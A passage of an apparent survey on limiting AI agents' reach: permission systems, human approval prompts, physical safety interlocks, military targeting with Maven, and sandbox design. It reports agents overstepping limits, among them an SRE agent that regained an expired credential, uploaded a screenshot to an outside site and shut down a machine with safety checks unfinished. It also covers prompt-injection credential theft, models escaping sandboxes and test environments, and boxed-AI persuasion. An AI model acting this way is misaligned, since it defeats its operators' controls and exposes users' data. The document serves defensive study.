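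In the main Progent experiments, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The headline 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and does not test Progent's strongest guarantee. Refusing every expansion was safer, and careful human review reduced attack success to zero. Freezing the first set of rules made the agent less safe and reduced the number of tasks it completed, compared with automatic approval. This result is the most direct evidence here that permissions should change with the task, as long as they mostly become narrower.

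*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, that poisoned tool output might lead an update to loosen the limits, and that the system does nothing about attacks that change only the agent's text. The solver deals with silent loosening, but a user can still approve the wrong expansion. Progent also can't yet govern agents that click on a screen, because a click has no recipient or amount for a rule to check.

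AgentWarden was designed to learn the smallest useful set of tools by trial and error. In production testing, the learned policy offered a single memory-search tool for every kind of task, and the system fell back on fixed rules. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to training in a simulated environment that rewarded short tool lists.

Even a perfect calculation may not produce one correct answer, because two permissions can each be sufficient and minimal without either containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) makes this point. For example, one permission might let an agent read every file in one folder, while another lets it read one type of file in every folder. Which is safer depends on what the files contain. There is also no agreed way to score these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting wrongly refused calls,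 delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Least autonomy

The systems above limit what one agent may do. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what they allow in combination, especially when agents influence each other. Suppose one agent can edit a firm's list of suppliers and another can pay anyone on it. Neither can steal money alone, but an attacker who controls the first can add themselves to the list and have the second pay them.

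Parisel places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions and departments below. The distance between two actions depends on the depth *D* of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as zero:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*F* ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive data. When *F* is 1.75, two resources that share only the company have a distance of 0.875. The distance falls to about 0.22 if they also share a division, and to about 0.05 if they share a department as well.

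Least autonomy then sets three conditions. The actions of an agent and the agents it can influence must not together span more than a chosen distance. The company must authorize every strong influence between agents. Agents must not combine in forbidden ways, such as one influencing another whose approval it needs.

In Parisel's example company, one agent writes audit evidence and reads legal files in another part of the business. Its two permissions are 0.875 apart, which exceeds the chosen limit of 0.5 even though the agent influences nobody. A reviewer checking each permission separately could easily miss this.

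No experiment supports the theory, which has only this invented company as an example, and someone has to choose the thresholds. Its distance measure also ignores what an action does. The distance between reading the customer database and wiping it is zero because both actions involve the same resource. Least autonomy may help a company find dangerous combinations, but the company still needs least privilege to keep an agent from wiping the database.

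### A year with Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026, Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, an account of a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The engineers described four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub credential expired, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for reuse.
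- It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free website that extracts text.
- It found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- Its instructions required five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third. The agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut the machine down anyway.

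The first incident shows why short-lived credentials aren't enough when an agent can reach the system that issues them. Microsoft moved that system out of the agent's environment and isolated the environment from the network by default. The agent's tools now receive a placeholder instead of a real credential, so the agent has no real credential to copy or leak. A proxy outside the environment exchanges the placeholder for the real credential, for a single request to an approved destination.

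This would not have saved the virtual machine, because the agent had the authority to shut it down and the action went through a path that the approval policy didn't cover. Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. The engineers consider this safe but crude, because it treats restarting a test machine like restarting a critical server. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. If a safety check were missing, the guard would send the decision to a person.

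Microsoft gives no figures for harm prevented or work lost, so its account is better evidence of how permissions fail than of how well the new ones work. Microsoft also reports gaps that its engineers have since closed. One let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Another let an outside tool server quietly expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server.

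### Human approval

When a manager approves a payment, the agent gets permission for one call. Approval is the narrowest permission a firm can grant, but only if the manager reads the request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before letting it change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests were probably fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The share of harmful requests they refused would be a better measure. But Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

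Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless, and is nearly always right. When a harmful request does arrive, it looks much like the others. Reading 100 prompts for 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and most days it changes nothing.

The usual reply is that fewer, better-placed prompts would get more attention. Anthropic cut prompts by 84% by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, which would reduce those 50 minutes to eight. In MiniScope's Gmail simulation, a simulated user had to confirm requests a quarter as often when each approval covered a group of related operations. However, each approval then allows more. Anthropic also offers an automatic mode in which another model reviews actions. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but misses about 17% of actions where Claude goes further than it should.

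When the agent must ask for approval also matters. The office agent could pay a known supplier the agreed fee without asking, but need approval when the account number changes. The prompt should show both numbers, because a manager who sees only "Pay the March invoice?" cannot spot the fraud. The person approving must also understand the request well enough to judge it. Anthropic expects a developer, but not an ordinary office worker, to understand a shell command, so it gives Claude Cowork firmer boundaries.

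The case for fewer approvals is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figures make it look. Anthropic's 84% is the reduction in prompts, and it doesn't show whether users caught more of the harmful ones. Progent's reviewers stopped every attack, but they were checking a benchmark full of attacks, which is easier than catching the one bad request a manager might see in a year.

### Harm through access the task needs

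During a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Tighter permissions could have prevented this, because the apparent task did not need the credentials.

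Harm is harder to prevent when the harmful action needs the same access as the useful one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope does not stop an attacker from misusing a permission the user has already granted. When Progent failed on ASB, the malicious tools usually had names and descriptions so close to those of legitimate ones that Shi and colleagues doubted a person could tell them apart. This kind of harm can also happen without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes how an agent can misunderstand a vague request and delete the wrong files with permissions it legitimately holds.

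Narrower permissions can still make such harm much smaller. An office agent with full access to the bank account could lose the entire balance. If it can pay only approved suppliers, once a month and up to the contract fee, the most it can lose on the cleaner is $840 a month for work that nobody did. No permission can reduce that loss to zero while the agent still pays the cleaner, because the bank has no way to check whether the office was cleaned.

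Some jobs can't be done without dangerous access. An agent that manages a company's backups, for example, has to delete old copies to make room for new ones. A rule that always keeps the newest three would prevent it from deleting everything, but if all three contain corrupted data, the agent could still delete an older copy that the company needs.

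## How can an agent's reach into the physical world be restricted?

Actuation means taking an action that changes something outside the agent. A backup can often reverse a change in software, such as a deleted record. Physical damage is more often permanent. A firm can replace a flooded server, but nobody can undo a death or recapture toxic gas that has escaped.

Machinery can also have built-in protections. A typical boiler has a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure exceeds a set value. The valve opens whether the command that overheated the water came from a person, a thermostat or a language model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety arguments in aviation or nuclear engineering traditionally rely on components that behave predictably. Language models fit such arguments poorly, because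 developers discover many of their abilities only after training and suppliers may update them without notice. An engineer can still calculate what the valve will do after the model controlling the boiler is updated.

### Four ways to connect an agent to a boiler

Suppose the small firm wants its office agent to manage the heating. It could connect the agent to the boiler in four ways, with the weakest protection first:

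| Design | What happens if the agent requests 120 °C | How the protection can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice without execution | A caretaker reads the request and decides | The caretaker stops reading and turns the dial |
| Commands within a safe range | The boiler's software refuses anything above 80 °C | The agent does damage with permitted commands |
| Independent safety controller | A second controller takes over before the water overheats | Its sensor is wrong, or it takes over too late |
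| Hard-wired trip or mechanical stop | A switch cuts off the fuel, or the relief valve opens | A part sticks, or somebody has disabled it |

An agent that can only advise a caretaker controls nothing itself, so this seems the safest design. However, it relies on the caretaker's attention, which fades after hundreds of sensible requests, as people's attention does with approval prompts in software. It is also too slow for machines that need a new command many times a second.

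A safe range works without anyone's attention, but it applies to each command separately. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Both commands are normal, but their timing caused the damage. A fixed range can also be stricter than necessary. A robot arm limited to a speed that is safe beside a wall must move that slowly even when the nearest wall is three meters away.

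### A limit that tightens near danger

A control barrier function solves the second problem by making the limit depend on the situation. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the machine's state (its position, for example) so that *h* ≥ 0 marks the safe states. The control software then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. When *h* reaches zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so *h* can't fall any further. The fastest decline the condition allows is *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

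For a robot arm approaching a wall, *h* can be the distance left before the arm touches it. With α = 2 per second and 0.1 m left, *h* may fall by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m each second, so the arm's speed toward the wall may not exceed 0.2 m/s. The limit changes with the distance:

| Distance left | Highest speed toward the wall |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s |
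| 0 | 0 |

If a model commands a speed of 0.15 m/s toward the wall from 0.1 m away, the software passes the command on unchanged. If the model commands 0.5 m/s, the software substitutes the nearest permitted speed, 0.2 m/s. The arm can still move away from the wall at any speed. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as "computationally fast and minimally invasive" for these reasons, and notes that engineers have used them on a wide range of machines.

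The guarantee depends on the arm's brakes and sensors. To stay within the limit, the arm must slow down at a rate of up to α times its speed. If it can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it can only follow the rule at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, so it needs either a speed cap or a smaller α. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the arm may hit the wall at 6 cm/s while the software still calculates that there is distance left. That probably wouldn't damage the wall, but a similar error could injure a person if the arm was holding a knife.

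### Robots that take instructions in words

People will expect a robot directed by a language model to follow rules like "Don't carry the coffee over the laptop," which are much harder to write as formulas than a distance to a wall. *From Words to Safety* (2025) observes that work on such robots has focused on completing tasks and that only a handful of projects had tried to derive explicit safety constraints from language.

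Researchers have since tried adding filters to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Some filters prevent collisions, while others take account of what the objects are. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether one learned filter can enforce many constraints written in ordinary language, including some it was not trained on. The paper compares this filter with specialized ones and tests how well eleven vision-language models can judge whether a robot has broken a constraint.

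These filters run separately from the model that directs the robot, so the model can't get past them by persuasion. But what counts as "too close to the laptop" is learned. The mathematics guarantees only that *h* stays above zero, and if a model has estimated *h* badly, the laptop may be at risk even when *h* is positive. It would be sensible to rely on measured distance where people could be hurt, and to use learned filters for lesser risks such as spilling coffee.

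### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture puts a second controller beside the first. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts:

- A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. It performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety, so a language model could fill this role.
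- A safety controller can bring the machine back from danger. Engineers keep it simple enough to verify.
- A monitor watches the machine and decides which controller is in charge.

Some fighter aircraft have a system of this kind, called Auto GCAS, which prevents them from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the system's safety controller as a predefined maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The pilot acts as the complex controller and does not need to be verified.

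*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty. Suppose a warehouse cart travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1 m to stop, plus 0.5 m if the monitor and brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, so the monitor must switch to braking at least 1.5 m before an obstacle. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the distance grows to 2.5 m. A monitor set for a dry floor would then switch a meter too late, while one set for a wet floor would stop the cart unnecessarily on most days. The paper's method calculates every position a vehicle could reach in the next few moments, and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach.

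*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that the safety controller often performs worse than the complex one, so needless switches reduce performance. A provably safe controller can also be hard to build, so *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes checking the backup controller's plans instead. Before the machine carries out a complex command, the backup controller must produce a plan for staying safe afterward, and a small trusted program checks that plan. If the plan fails, the machine follows the last plan that passed. This keeps the machine safe even if the backup controller has errors, as long as the checking program has none.

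Simplex suits agents well because it doesn't require understanding how the model works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing and verification, particularly where complete verification isn't feasible. But it requires danger to be defined in physical terms, and it needs a safe state to return to. Stopping is safe for a cart but not possible for an aircraft in flight, and no simple maneuver makes a half-finished surgical operation safe.

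### Trips that work without the agent

Refineries and chemical plants usually have a control system that runs the process and a separate safety instrumented system that shuts valves or cuts power only when a pressure, temperature or level crosses a limit. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the control system should leave it intact.

That separation makes accidents much rarer. Suppose an agent running a reactor pushes it past a dangerous pressure once a year, and the trip fails one time in 1,000. The plant can expect an accident about once every 1,000 years. If both systems read the same pressure sensor, and a faulty reading causes one in 100 of those excursions, the trip will miss those too. The plant can then expect an accident about once every 100 years, however reliable the rest of the trip is.

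The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for safety checks that an earlier model had also made in hardware, and it gave at least six patients massive overdoses. The earlier model had some of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone.

A safety trip that contains a computer can itself be vulnerable. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware later named Triton. A physical key on the controllers was in the position that allowed reprogramming. The plant shut down, apparently because of a mistake by the attackers, and the investigation that followed exposed them. An agent with a shell and a path through the network might be able to reach such a controller too, but it can't reprogram a purely mechanical trip, such as one that uses a spring.

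Industrial robots have to meet similar requirements. The main international standard for them, ISO 10218, received its first major revision since 2011 after nearly eight years of work, according to *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), an announcement by the Association for Advancing Automation. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, reports that the 2011 version required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. The new version also adds cybersecurity requirements, which become more important once a networked agent can send commands to the robot. But the standard covers only industrial robots. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists military, surgical and space robots among those excluded, though their makers can borrow its principles. The standard also doesn't cover household robots directed by a language model.

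### When a design becomes matter

An agent may design something dangerous without controlling any machinery. A genetic sequence cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and most laboratories order their synthetic DNA from specialized companies. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can block a dangerous design before it is made, and it works the same way whether a person or a model produced the design.

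Buyers can avoid screening by ordering from a company that skips it. Screening can also miss a new design that resembles nothing on the list, and customers may lie. Stricter matching catches more dangerous orders but also delays more harmless ones, including orders from vaccine developers. Customer checks help most when the sequence alone is ambiguous.

Remote laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers send over the internet, can add another check. The operator controls which materials are in the building, and can accept familiar procedures automatically and have a scientist review the rest. An agent with an account can do only what the operator allows through the laboratory. These checks reduce the danger from a model that has the relevant knowledge, but only if the staff can recognize a harmful experiment when each of its steps looks ordinary.

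### Reserving the use of force to people

Engineers can define safety for a robot arm as a distance from people, because the arm should never hit anyone, but a weapon is supposed to destroy things. The same missile at the same speed may be lawful against a naval base and a war crime against a school. Limits on speed or force can't distinguish the two attacks, so a person or a machine has to judge what the target is.

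Those who want only people to make that judgment argue that it requires understanding context and law, and that somebody must answer for a death. A person can also refuse an order. One officer's mistake usually affects a few strikes, while a fault in shared software can affect thousands.

The main argument against requiring human judgment is that people make terrible mistakes too. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. If the same were true of targeting, insisting on human judgment would lead to more deaths. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the US military's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. Better evidence may be hard to get.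 According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without such records, nobody can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't.

"Human authorization" can also involve very different amounts of work. The US military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that parts of the process can run automatically until a person only has to approve the target. That approval might follow a week of studying the site or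 a five-second glance at it.

### The strike on Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), though other counts differ somewhat. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so most of what follows comes from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

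The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US records still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing Los Angeles Times reporting. People reviewed the building several times afterward without correcting the entry. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets, that some staff trusted these recommendations too much, and that no specialist in civilian harm assessed it before the strike.

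The case suggests that a human decision offers little protection when the person deciding relies on the same faulty record as the software. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that it ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision. If so, the reviewers were much like a safety trip that shares its pressure sensor with the controller. A recent satellite image or an internet search could have given them an independent check.

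It is much less clear that AI caused the error. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They thought the compound had probably been on a US target list compiled over decades, and that people would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Software that compared old and new images might have spotted the school. Bloomberg later included overreliance on AI among the causes, but also reported that the record was outdated. Reviewers had missed the mistake for years without Maven, so the reporting doesn't show whether a slower process would have caught it.

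The pace of the strikes also doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel and can check targets beforehand. At half an hour each, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, which 21 people working around the clock could complete in a day. A large military has enough people to do that, so hasty review is partly a staffing decision. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the regional command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

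Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan also reports that the company later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible, though it is not an admission that Palantir caused the failure.

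Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterward. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would work like a trip for a military campaign, pausing it after one school is hit and possibly preventing a strike on a second.

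### Agents that act through people

An agent that controls no machinery can still ask people to act for it. The office agent could email the caretaker in the manager's name, asking them to turn up the boiler. It could also divide a harmful job among several people, so that one orders a part, another delivers it, a third installs it, and none has reason to worry.

If the firm's only protection is that the agent has no connection to the boiler, a caretaker can defeat it by turning the dial at the agent's request. A relief valve would still open, regardless of who turned the dial. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that other routes need examination too. A valve would not prevent harm to a patient from a false medical record, or to a town from a convincing but invented evacuation order.

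An agent could also persuade a technician to disable the valve, perhaps by describing the job as routine maintenance. The firm can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any work on a safety device and requiring each of them to confirm the order by calling a number already on file.

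## What can a sandbox hold back, and what can it not?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and networks a program can reach. An agent can act freely inside it, and the operator only has to guard the boundary. Writers on AI risk discussed the same idea long before such agents existed. They also recognized that a confined AI may be able to persuade someone to let it out.

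### The AI in a box

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2011), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the proposal to box an AI. The AI would have no physical manipulators, and people would communicate with it only through text. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sets out the main arguments.

The AI's operators would confine it physically and limit what it could communicate. The physical box might be a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) in a concrete bunker. The paper favors crude barriers over clever ones, because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, couldn't break through a wall. To prevent some long-term plans, the operators could reset the AI after each run. They could also restrict its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

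Each choice among three answers sends at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, through that channel. A 2,000-character page of English carries very roughly 2,000 bits, so the AI would need more than 1,200 answers to convey as much as one page. If it could state probabilities to three significant figures, it would have about 1,000 options for each answer and would need only about 200 answers. A narrow channel makes persuasion slow, but the AI could still steer people through its answers, for example by saying "yes" to the wrong research project.

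The paper's main reason not to rely on a sandbox is that the AI could influence the people around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in five conversations with people who would receive $10 if they kept him in. Three of them let him out. These games are weak evidence of how a trained guard with a lot to lose would act, though a highly capable AI might also be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. It could offer its guards a cure for a disease, give them a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off.

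The paper nevertheless defends boxing. A well-built box prevents every escape that doesn't depend on a person, which helps even if some people can be persuaded to let the AI out. It is also easier to agree on what makes a boxed AI safe than on what values an autonomous one should have. Libertarians and communists would disagree about those values, but both would accept an AI that stayed in its box and answered accurately.

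Operators can also test a random sample of the AI's past answers. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. However, an AI that lied once in 10,000 answers would pass that test about 90% of the time.

Today's agents have little in common with this oracle. A coding agent needs files, a shell and often the internet to do its job, so it would be useless if it could only answer "yes" or "no". Its sandbox has to allow many actions while blocking harmful ones.

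### What each layer isolates

Most sandboxes control a program's access to the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program must make requests to the kernel, called system calls, to open a file, start another program or use the network. If an agent can exploit a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host computer, it may gain control of the whole machine.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, distinguishes two boundaries. One lies between the sandbox and the host computer, and protects the host's files and programs. The other lies between the sandbox and the network. It keeps the data inside from leaking and protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other, so operators usually combine several layers:

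| Layer | What it isolates | What the agent still shares or can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | Files, networks and system calls outside a program's permitted set | The host's kernel and any file the rules leave readable |
| Container | The program's view of files, processes and networks | The host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | A whole simulated computer with its own kernel | The physical hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any folder the user connects |
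| Network allowlist | Every destination that is not on the list | Everything the listed destinations can do |
| Credentials kept outside | The passwords and keys themselves | The authority that comes with them |
| Physical disconnection | All networks | Staff, power, and any drive that someone carries in or out |

Process restrictions are the lightest layer of a sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026) is designed to start them in under 10 milliseconds, because a container's overhead can be excessive for code that runs for only 50 milliseconds.

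Containers give each program a separate view of the computer, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the real kernel. *Sandlock* notes that this can slow or break software that relies on unusual system calls. The delay may hardly matter for an agent. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The separation is also incomplete, because gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026).

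A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to control the host. An ordinary virtual machine simulates many devices, and each might contain a flaw. A microVM leaves out most of these devices and starts quickly enough that *Tracekit Box* can give every job a new microVM.

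*Tracekit Box* keeps credentials outside the virtual machine and uses placeholders inside it, as Microsoft does for Azure SRE Agent. All traffic passes through its proxy, a program that inserts the real password in only one part of the request and removes it from any reply, in case a website repeats it.

Physically disconnecting the sandbox from the network is the strongest protection against a leak over the network. It also prevents the agent from using a model on somebody else's servers, so the owner needs enough hardware to run one locally. People still have to bring work in and take results out, and they may take something harmful out with them.

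*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested four open-source agents with five attacks that a sandbox should stop, such as stealing credentials or overwriting the agent's own program. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Only one succeeded against NemoClaw, which runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a sandbox. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the sandbox made most of the difference. One attack also succeeded against IronClaw, and none succeeded against Nanobot once the researchers had turned on its optional sandbox.

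The two attacks that got past a sandbox succeeded because of small mistakes. The researchers also tried to make each of the four agents message people it wasn't allowed to contact, and all four did. An agent that talks to its user through a messaging service can already message other people, and none of the four restricted whom it could write to.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's engineering account of May 2026 describes how the company chose different layers for three products, depending on what each agent had to do and how well its users could supervise it.

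In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so a mistake can't damage the user's own files, but the agent also can't work on them in place. Anthropic's main concern with this design was to protect its own servers and keep users' data separate.

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and needs access to real projects. The sandbox that cut its permission prompts by 84% restricts its processes with tools built for Mac and Linux. The agent can read files but can write only inside its workspace, and it has no network access by default.

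The network rule is especially important because the agent can read so much, and a password does little harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. But some commands can run without the sandbox's restrictions. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce them for each command, and a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction can cause it not to.

Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The agent can reach the workspace folder the user selects and a settings folder, but no other files on the computer. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session. The user can revoke this token without changing any passwords.

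| Design | Limit on the damage | Cost | Burden on the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | One session's container on Anthropic's servers | Time to start the container, and no lasting workspace | None |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | The local workspace, unless a command runs outside the sandbox | Very little delay | Must understand shell commands |
| Full virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The connected folders, plus any outside services the user adds | Time to start a whole virtual machine | Must choose which folders to connect |

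In the third design, the whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and networks the code can reach.

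Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and tended to break after updates. Some also had to work with databases and other programs on the host. These tools run with whatever access the host gives them, so the virtual machine limits only part of what the agent can do. Anthropic lets administrators decide which of these tools to allow.

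### An approved destination with an unwanted function

Anthropic found that its standard isolation software held up well, while the parts it had written itself were more likely to fail. Outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In three of them, Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder, so a malicious project could run a command without the user's agreement. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

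Cowork's network allowlist also failed. It had to include Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function, but that service accepts file uploads from any account holder. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a workspace file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic's proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

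A sandbox that lets an agent reach a site also lets it use every function the site offers. If the small firm's office agent may visit a file-sharing site to download invoices, it may also be able to upload the client list to a stranger's folder there. Anthropic's proxy now checks the account as well as the address, and accepts only requests that carry the token of the virtual machine they come from.

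The hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filter had all been dependable, and Anthropic advises choosing software that has already withstood years of attacks. That seems sensible, but Anthropic's experience doesn't show how strong the standard software is, because attackers usually try the newest and least tested part first and may never have seriously attacked the hypervisor. Custom parts are also hard to avoid, since no standard product could have identified which Anthropic account belonged to a particular Cowork user.

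### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

During tests in 2026, frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers reached beyond their test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. These incidents raised a question for security specialists, which Green (2026) took up in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

Many commentators blame the incidents on ordinary mistakes. Hermes (2026), in *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue*, summarizes the trade publication CSO Online's interviews with about half a dozen security professionals, who thought the developers had skipped basic precautions. In *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026), David Sancho, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, likewise treats the incidents as a reason to control agents' access and permissions.

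In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026). The agents didn't need to escape the sandbox, because the testers had deliberately given them internet access. The sandbox worked as intended, but it allowed actions the agents weren't authorized to take.

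Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which misconfiguration was also a cause. When outside organizations test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the company now requires them to use hardened sandboxes without internet access by default. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that these testers must also verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model continuously.

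Other specialists think isolation is becoming less dependable as models improve. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier endorses the results of an August test by the security company Trail of Bits. The tester had expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, and its frequent success "removed all doubt". The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many points of attack to contain a model with strong hacking skills, and that even running the machine with a display adds more.

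That result makes Anthropic's good experience with standard software, published three months earlier, less reassuring. But it concerns an off-the-shelf virtual machine with features that a microVM leaves out, so a microVM might fail less often. Still, running an agent in a virtual machine isn't enough to assume it is contained.

The two explanations are compatible. Suppose a sandbox has five flaws, any of which would let an agent out, and a model has a 1% chance of finding each one. Its chance of escaping is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. A better model with a 20% chance of finding each flaw would have a 67% chance of escaping from the same sandbox. If the operators fixed four of the five flaws, that chance would fall to 20%. Better configuration helps a great deal, but a mistake that was fairly safe with one model may let a more capable model escape.

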